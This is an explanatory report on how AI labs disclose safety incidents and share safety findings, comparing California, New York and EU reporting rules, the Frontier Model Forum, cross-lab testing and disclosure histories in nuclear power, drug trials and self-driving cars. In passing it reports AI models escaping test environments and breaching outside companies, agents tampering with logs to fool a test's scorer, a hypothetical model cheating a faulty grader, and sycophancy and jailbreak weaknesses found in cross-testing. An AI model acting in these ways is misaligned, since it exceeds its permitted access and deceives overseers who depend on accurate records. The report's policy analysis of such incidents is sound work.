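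Google decided that it did not need to make its three breaches public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google gave two reasons: the companies had suffered no harm, and Gemini had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Gemini's decision to stop is itself a safety finding. Anthropic's model did not stop in the same situation, according to ETV Bharat, and other developers would want to know why the two models behaved differently.

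On 16 September OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misalignment. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", often because staff waited until they had several cases to report together. Any employee can now flag a case, and senior technical staff decide whether to publish it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases may take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. The Medicare breach would have been a complex case, so the new deadlines would not have made OpenAI publish it sooner.

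### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

| | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| **California: SB 53** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| **New York: RAISE Act, from 2027** | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
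| **EU: Code of Practice** | Five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and national authorities |

California's deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines narrowly. The definition covers loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines the term. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it does so in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. New York's definition is nearly the same.

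None of the five incidents is known to have injured anyone, so the deception clause is the only one that might apply. It might cover the Hugging Face attack, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored their test, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as evading the developer's monitoring. The other four cases almost certainly fall outside the definition. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) likewise describes California's threshold as high.

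The European code covers more. The Hugging Face attack fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly well, and the breaches by Anthropic's and Google's models might fit too, depending on how the AI Office interprets "serious". The Next Web points out that the wiki posts fit none of the categories. The Medicare case might not count because the Australian agency initially rated its impact as low. If it did count, OpenAI's five days to report it would have run out by 17 August, more than three weeks before anyone in Australia heard about it.

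But even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Europe. None of these rules requires a lab to tell the public or the organisation whose systems its model entered. California also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so an incident could remain secret even if the lab reported it on time.

All the deadlines also start when the lab discovers the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to discover one. Anthropic could leave evidence of a breach unread from April to July without missing a deadline, and a lab that never reviewed its transcripts would have even less to report. A legal duty to search test records at regular intervals would address this delay more directly than a shorter deadline.

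### The case for delay

Labs have good reasons not to announce an incident on the day they discover it. First impressions are often wrong, and a premature statement could blame the wrong company or cause needless alarm. Publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it can help others exploit it. The victim may need time to change passwords and preserve evidence, and may have its own views about what should become public. After the Medicare breach, the Australian agency's head of cybersecurity wanted OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

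Security researchers face the same problem when they find flaws in other people's software. They usually tell the maker first and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure, as Anthropic did with the designers of HAWK. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days for a repair, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting flaws it finds in other organisations' software. The company did so in July, telling the maker of the compromised software within about a day.

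This practice permits a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the people who can fix the problem. In the Medicare case, silence between 10 and 15 September protected the portal while staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline. But the agency did not know about the flaw between 12 August and 10 September, so it could not fix it, and the silence in that period protected nobody. The need to investigate is a weak excuse for those 29 days, since a lab can send a short warning first and the details later. European data protection law already takes this approach, giving companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator and letting them supply the information in stages.

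OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack in stages. It published a brief admission after one day, presented the attack at a security conference on 5 August, and released the full technical report on 26 August. In October, Kwon accepted that the company should have handled the Medicare breach differently and told the inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support a legal duty to report breaches. The Australian government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

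## How does knowledge pass between labs without being published?

Labs sometimes learn of a safety problem from a contractor they share, as they did when the testing firm Irregular warned them in July 2026. They also learn about one another's problems by sharing information through an industry body, testing each other's models and hiring each other's staff. When knowledge gets out against a company's wishes, competitors usually learn it along with everyone else.

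| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | Confidential files |
| Cross-testing | Test results and ideas for tests | The other lab, then the public | Published reports |
| Staff movement | Skill, judgement, memories of what failed | The new employer | Usually none |
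| Whistleblowing | Warnings of danger or lawbreaking | Managers and officials, sometimes the press | A complaint, usually confidential |
| Lawsuits | Emails, testimony, logs | The parties, and the public if the court allows | Court files |
| Leaks | Whatever the leaker can reach | Journalists, rivals, the public | A copied document or a news story |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers. Members may tell each other about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and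 about people trying to steal or manipulate a model. They may also share signs that a model has a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve a filter or design a test.

It is unclear whether the agreement would cover the cheating model in the invented example. It applies to flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which seems broad enough, but the Forum's examples all involve attacks by outsiders. The remedy would also make a rival's model better at programming, so a cautious lawyer might doubt that this counts as a safety use. Even if the case did qualify, the lab would not have to share anything.

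Little is known about how much the members share. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It has also used shared information to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. But the Forum doesn't report how many exchanges took place or name any flaw that a member fixed as a result. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter notes in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that receives warnings but never gives any.

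Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. This is the use of the Forum that outsiders know most about, and it also protects the members' income. American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs US labs billions of dollars a year in profit. It is also a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Since companies have good reason to cooperate against a common competitor, this exchange is weak evidence that they would warn each other about embarrassing faults of their own.

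The commenter suggests that a private channel might make such warnings easier, because a lab's lawyers and press officers have less to fear from telling a few rivals than everyone. The Forum advises governments not to let participation trigger a duty to report to regulators, arguing that companies would then share less, which is probably true. But six companies could all know of a serious weakness while the authorities knew nothing, and a company outside the Forum, such as xAI, would have to find it alone. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

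Competition law also limits what rivals can tell one another, because companies that discuss their plans may end up agreeing to compete less. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. In the White House Accord of September 2026, the companies agreed to "meet regularly" to set safety standards. The newsletter suggests that this sentence might work as an antitrust waiver, but a one-page voluntary agreement seems a weak defence in court.

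### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. They exchanged results privately to catch misunderstandings, then published their reports on the same day in August. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), says the labs did this because much of the work on testing alignment takes place inside companies and "either isn't published or is published with significant delays", which can leave each lab with blind spots.

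Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the users and invented difficult situations from 250 starting prompts. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns with each model. Claude also scored the results, usually without being told which model was being tested. Bowman and colleagues found no model severely misaligned, and o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, and often a simple direct request was enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, and all six sometimes came to encourage users who seemed delusional.

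OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models it tested were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and hallucinated more. One set of prompts gave Claude an advantage because OpenAI's testers had developed it by attacking OpenAI's own models, and automatic graders made mistakes in one of the jailbreak tests. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

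OpenAI and Anthropic each gained something from testing the other's models that it could not easily have produced alone. OpenAI welcomed scenarios in areas it had not prioritized, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic improved its testing tools and released some of them for others to use. But the labs learned how the models behaved and very little about why. Each used the interface that ordinary developers use, with some outside filters relaxed, and Anthropic could not use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning. Neither lab examined how the other had trained its models, so neither would have learned of a faulty grader in the other's training. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, so some of the published faults were in models it was already replacing.

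The Information reported in September that the two companies were negotiating a more formal, legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The agreement would exclude unreleased models, and it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it, according to AzerNEWS' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. They would also agree not to keep each other's data. That would protect trade secrets, but if the rule covers test transcripts, a lab that later learned of a new kind of misbehaviour could not search the old results for it. Anthropic found its own 2026 breaches through that kind of search.

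OpenAI has confirmed that it, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). It is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would reportedly set rules for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. A common duty to report incidents would go further than the Forum's agreement, which always allows members to stay silent, but nobody has yet said how the body would enforce such a duty.

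### How fast secrets travel

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about their new technology. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) reported that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Information spread when staff changed jobs, engineers talked to each other, suppliers and customers passed on what they had seen, and competitors read patents and took products apart. These figures are the firms' own estimates, and rivals who knew how a technology worked could not necessarily reproduce it.

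No comparable survey of AI methods seems to exist. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and a later estimate, using a different measure, put the gap at about three months. These figures measure performance, so they can't show whether the trailing developers learned a secret or worked it out themselves. OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method. DeepSeek may have found the method independently. OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether it had improperly taken data from OpenAI's models.

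### What researchers take with them

Senior researchers often change employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who once led safety work at OpenAI, reportedly returned there from Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

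Confidentiality agreements generally forbid departing employees to take a company's files or reveal its secrets, often with no time limit, and trade secret law also prohibits this. But California does not enforce contracts that ban people from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco lab and start at another within days. British law gives employees less protection. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had contractually barred some of its staff in Britain from working for a competitor for up to a year, which is long enough for much of what they know to go out of date.

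The law lets people keep their general skill and experience when they change jobs, but nobody can say exactly where these end and an employer's secrets begin. In the invented example, an engineer who moved to a rival could not hand over her old employer's grader or describe its design. But she would almost certainly notice if scores at the new lab climbed in the same suspicious way. She might then suggest, without explaining why, that someone read through the model's work. Her new colleagues would gain a useful warning but none of the evidence for it, and they would have to repeat the investigation to check whether it applied to their own models.

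Companies have sued when they thought a recruit took confidential information to a new employer. In 2025 xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. These are only accusations, and such lawsuits are a poor guide to how knowledge usually passes between labs, because a company can trace a copied file much more easily than a remark in a meeting.

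### Do safety methods spread as easily?

Some safety techniques have spread between labs when researchers changed jobs. Jan Leike was at DeepMind when he helped write the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which used the method to train Claude. Because anyone could read the paper, these researchers mainly took with them the practical skill of making the method work. Labs also have less reason to sue over a safety technique than over other techniques, and many safety researchers want rivals to adopt their ideas.

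General safety methods therefore probably spread between labs about as well as methods for making models more capable, but knowledge of particular faults is likely to spread less well. Labs recruit people mainly for what they can help to build, and Weng's reported new job concerns AI systems that improve other AI systems. Interviewers are more likely to ask what worked than which safeguards failed, and a candidate who volunteered the failures might be revealing a former employer's secret. Even a recruit who knows that a safeguard is worth having must persuade the new employer to devote computing power to it, without being able to show the results that convinced the old one. This argument rests on incentives, because nobody has measured how well either kind of knowledge spreads.

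### Whistleblowers

Employees who want to warn the public rather than another lab face more obstacles. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention the agreement. They risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI apologised, released former staff from the promise and let them keep their shares.

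Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and six who signed anonymously, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such promises, set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts, and many of AI's dangers were not yet illegal. The letter contained no specific technical findings, so rival labs could learn from it that some insiders were worried, but not which faults to look for.

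California's SB 53 has met some of these demands since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the Act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The two engineers in the invented example would probably not qualify. This part of the Act also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper or an outside safety organisation, which is where OpenAI alleged that the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 had sent confidential information.

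Federal trade secret law gives everyone a narrower protection, which lets them pass a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can extend to people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent.

Insiders can describe things that no published document mentions, but each sees only part of a company, and if they may not show any documents, readers have to take their word for the rest. Those who speak also tend to be unusually worried or able to afford losing their job, while a contented colleague who knows something equally important has little reason to come forward. A report to an official may be more useful than a public letter because the official can demand the files, but other labs will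 normally never hear about the report.

### Lawsuits

A court can compel a company to hand over records it would never have published, and people to testify under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its non-profit origins. In response, OpenAI published a 2016 email in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" behind advanced AI. Sutskever testified in the lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo on Sam Altman's conduct for the board's independent directors before the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. He said he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

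Court evidence is more reliable than most, because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution and the other side can challenge a misleading extract. It is also highly selective. Musk's case was about money, control and promises, so his lawyers had little reason to ask how OpenAI's models misbehaved. Cases about harm to users are more relevant to safety. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, his parents alleged that OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If the claim is correct, other developers could learn from it that flagging dangerous messages is of little use unless the flags lead to action.

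Lawsuits can also preserve records. In May 2025, a judge hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted several months and was meant to protect evidence about copyright. Much of what the parties exchange in such cases stays under seal, and a settlement can keep it from becoming public.

### Leaks

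Leaks are quicker than lawsuits but harder to check. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size and design, which OpenAI had left out of its technical report. OpenAI never confirmed the details, so competitors had to decide how far to rely on them. A leaked document is better evidence, particularly if the company confirms that it is genuine. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Hundreds of people may already have been able to read the rules, but Meta removed those passages only after the leak.

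A leaker can remain anonymous, which lowers their risk but leaves readers guessing at the motive. The leaker might be a worried engineer, a disappointed rival or an executive trying to influence investors. Leakers and journalists also choose material that people will want to read. Rules that let a chatbot flirt with children make headlines around the world, but a flaw in an automatic grader probably would not, even though it might matter more to another lab.

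## What happened when companies in other industries kept safety findings to themselves?

Companies in older industries have also learned of dangers in their products and failed to tell the people who needed to know. Some hid the finding on purpose, while in others a warning was raised internally but not passed on. Courts, commissions and researchers later worked out who had known what, and when, in more detail than anyone yet can for AI labs.

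### The warning before Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Water escaped through the valve and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

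Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated the incident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memo that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" at full power. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), he urged the company in the strongest terms to give operators clear instructions. An NRC official raised the same danger in January 1978, and an engineer at another utility sent his own analysis to both organisations. Neither organisation warned the companies running the plants. Babcock & Wilcox also had not told its customers that valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at plants it supplied.

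The same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, 13 months after the engineer's memo. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, although it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They worried that the reactor was filling with water and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the flow.

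The Commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired, but the damaged reactor never ran again. The Commission expected the radiation to have a negligible effect on people's physical health, but found that many people nearby had suffered severe but brief mental stress.

The Commission pieced this history together from more than 150 formal depositions and many documents. It blamed a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety questions but did not see them through, and the lessons did not reach those who most needed them. It did not find that anyone had set out to hide the memo. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when knowledge of the agents' message board did not get from staff to the leaders responsible for incidents. In both cases somebody needed to be responsible for passing the warning on, and a rule against secrecy would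 have done little to help.

### Drug trials that never reached the journals

Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the trials they use to seek approval for a drug, but for a long time they could choose which to publish. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three were presented as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published trial would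 have thought that 94% had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients differ from one another). In the FDA's data, the average effect size was 0.37 for the trials that reached a journal, which had 9,115 patients, and 0.15 for those that did not, which had 3,449. Weighting each group by its number of patients gives the average for all the trials:

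(9,115 × 0.37 + 3,449 × 0.15) / 12,564 = 0.31

Someone who saw only the published trials would therefore overestimate the benefit by about a fifth, even if every article reported its own trial accurately. Many articles did not, and the effect size calculated from the articles was 0.41, or 32% too high, partly because some replaced the result the researchers had originally promised to measure with a favourable one. Turner and colleagues used a more elaborate method than this calculation but also arrived at 0.31 for the full set.

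The drugs did work better than a placebo on average, so there was no identifiable disaster like the one at Three Mile Island. But doctors and patients weighed side effects against an exaggerated benefit for up to two decades, and thousands of people volunteered for trials whose results their doctors never saw. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Selective reporting extends well beyond antidepressants, and the review *Reporting bias in medical research* found it in 40 medical indications.

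The FDA had the full results all along, so giving them to a regulator was not enough to inform doctors. Researchers found the bias because they could get the FDA's reviews, through freedom of information requests for the older drugs and from the agency's website for the newer ones. They could not get the risk summaries that AI labs file in California, because the state keeps them confidential.

### PFOA in DuPont's archives

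DuPont kept what it knew about the chemical PFOA to itself for much longer. PFOA belongs to the PFAS family of synthetic chemicals, which resist heat, water and grease and hardly break down in nature. DuPont bought it from 3M and used it to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *The Devil They Knew* (2023), by Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff, reconstructs what the two manufacturers knew, using internal documents from 1961 to 2006 now in a university archive.

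In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 a DuPont-funded laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled. In 1981, after 3M reported eye defects in unborn rats, DuPont checked the pregnancies of women in its Teflon division and found that two of a handful of babies had birth defects. Two cases in such a small group could have been chance, but that was a reason to tell researchers who could study a larger group. By 1984 DuPont had also found PFOA in tap water near the plant. It told neither the people drinking the water nor the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), although federal law required companies to report evidence of substantial risk.

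A local farmer whose cattle were dying made the matter public. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued DuPont in 1999, obtained more than 100,000 pages of its records through the court and sent the most important ones to the EPA in 2001. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claim that it had withheld information, without admitting liability. By then a separate lawsuit had led to a health study of about 69,000 residents, and by 2012 a panel of scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont and a company it had spun off paid another $671 million in 2017 to settle about 3,550 residents' claims. If DuPont had disclosed what it knew in 1984, the residents could have stopped drinking the water almost two decades earlier.

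Documents that lawyers obtain to prove a case are likely to show a company at its worst, so DuPont's files are a poor guide to how chemical companies usually behave. But they are good evidence of what DuPont knew, because its own staff wrote them at the time. Bilott could get them only because DuPont had kept them. The report on birth defects was about 19 years old when the court ordered DuPont to hand over its files. If DuPont had kept its files for only five years, the period California requires for redacted AI documents, Bilott would have found very little.

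### Why self-driving car companies guard crash data

Self-driving cars are the closest of these products to AI models, because they also rely on machine learning and their makers compete fiercely. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. Other developers could use these records to prepare their own cars for rare events, such as a strange object in the road. In one test that Sandhaus and colleagues cite, a standard measure of how many objects the software found fell to 12.8% because the training data had too few unusual cases.

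Earlier efforts to encourage sharing concentrated on better tools, but the interviews suggested that companies lack incentives to share. Crash records take a lot of work to assemble, and they can reveal how a company's models work and how the company improves them. Even teams within the same company argue over who may have them. The interviewees also regarded safety knowledge as private property that gives their employer a competitive advantage. Twelve interviews can't show how common this view is, or whether any crash happened because one company withheld data from another.

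The law does little to overcome this reluctance. In the United States, companies report crashes on forms that leave out most of what an engineer would want to know. New European cars with advanced automation must carry a "black box", but Sandhaus and colleagues note that it does not record where or when a crash happened. The companies release data voluntarily, but mostly from everyday driving.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day, according to an inquiry by a law firm Cruise hired. Staff tried to show the regulators a video but did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits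 three weeks later. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service that December. Cruise withheld the information for only weeks, but doing so probably damaged the company more than the accident alone would have.

Car companies face two pressures that AI labs mostly don't. Passengers know what a crash is and want to avoid one, and California requires a permit before a driverless taxi can carry the public, whereas a lab needs no permit to release a model there. If car companies guard their crash data despite these pressures, AI labs probably won't volunteer everything they know. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies put dangerous road situations into a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them. This compromise would suit AI labs too, since a lab could share the task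 on which its model cheated without sharing the model or its training method.

### Three systems for bringing findings out

After accidents and scandals, three industries set up lasting arrangements to collect safety findings and pass them on.

| | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Trial registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Companies that run nuclear plants | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Companies and researchers that run trials |
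| **Who receives the reports** | INPO, which sends the lessons to other operators | NASA, which publishes them without names | The public |
| **Protection for reporters** | INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential | Anonymity, and usually no penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days | None |
| **Is it compulsory?** | No, but every American operator belongs | No | Yes, for many trials |

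#### Nuclear operators

American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its staff study mishaps at each plant, decide which ones could happen elsewhere and warn the other operators, the step that Babcock & Wilcox missed. INPO also sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to inspect and grade each site about every two years. The grades affect what operators pay for insurance. The public sees very little of this. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports because INPO had given them to the agency voluntarily.

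Sudden unplanned shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably contributed to the fall, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period, and operators lose money whenever a reactor stops. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to close a plant. For example, INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty.

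INPO has not prevented every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant's operator later accepted that its employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition, and paid $28 million.

#### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

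The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts alert the FAA or the airlines to urgent hazards and remove anything that could identify the reporter. Reports of crimes or accidents do not get this protection.

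People in aviation trust the system enough to have sent it about two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but the system's contribution is hard to measure because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. NASA warns against using the reports to calculate how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

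#### Drug trials

A trial registry requires companies to announce a trial before they know its result, so others can tell later if the trial went unreported. The United States opened its public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post basic results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 were reported accurately in journals. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were reported accurately, compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. The journal articles overstated the effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older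 drugs, and by almost nothing when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

The list of trials contains a further hint that registration helped. It gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in a journal, although two appeared only in a combined article that made them look successful. Six of the eight trials without a number were never published. Registration may not explain the difference, because some of the unregistered trials were probably older and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug.

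Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway. Evidence from heart research also suggests that such rules make a difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 57% of large heart trials funded by the US government and published before 2000 had found a benefit, compared with 8% of those published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance. Enforcement is still weak. By the time of the 2022 comparison, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines for missing results but had not.

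### Could these systems work for AI labs?

INPO is probably the hardest of the three to copy. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, and an accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. An accident at one AI lab could also turn the public against the others, but the labs compete for the same customers and researchers, so they have more to lose by helping one another. The Frontier Model Forum can pass on warnings as INPO does, but it does not inspect or grade its members, and no regulator backs it with the power to shut a member down, as the NRC backs INPO.

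Lessons from one reactor were also easier to apply to another than lessons about AI models are, because Babcock & Wilcox had sold similar equipment to several utilities. A warning from Davis-Besse applied almost unchanged at Three Mile Island and would have stayed useful for decades. AI labs train their models on different data with different methods, so a fault in one lab's model may not exist in another's, and warnings about AI models go out of date much sooner.

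A confidential reporting system like NASA's looks more promising. An engineer whose badly set-up test let a model reach the internet could tell a neutral body what went wrong, and other labs could check their own tests. NASA's guarantee worked because pilots mainly needed protection from their regulator, the FAA, which agreed not to use the reports against them. But AI researchers have more to fear from their employers, so the labs would have to make a similar promise, or legislators would have to require one.

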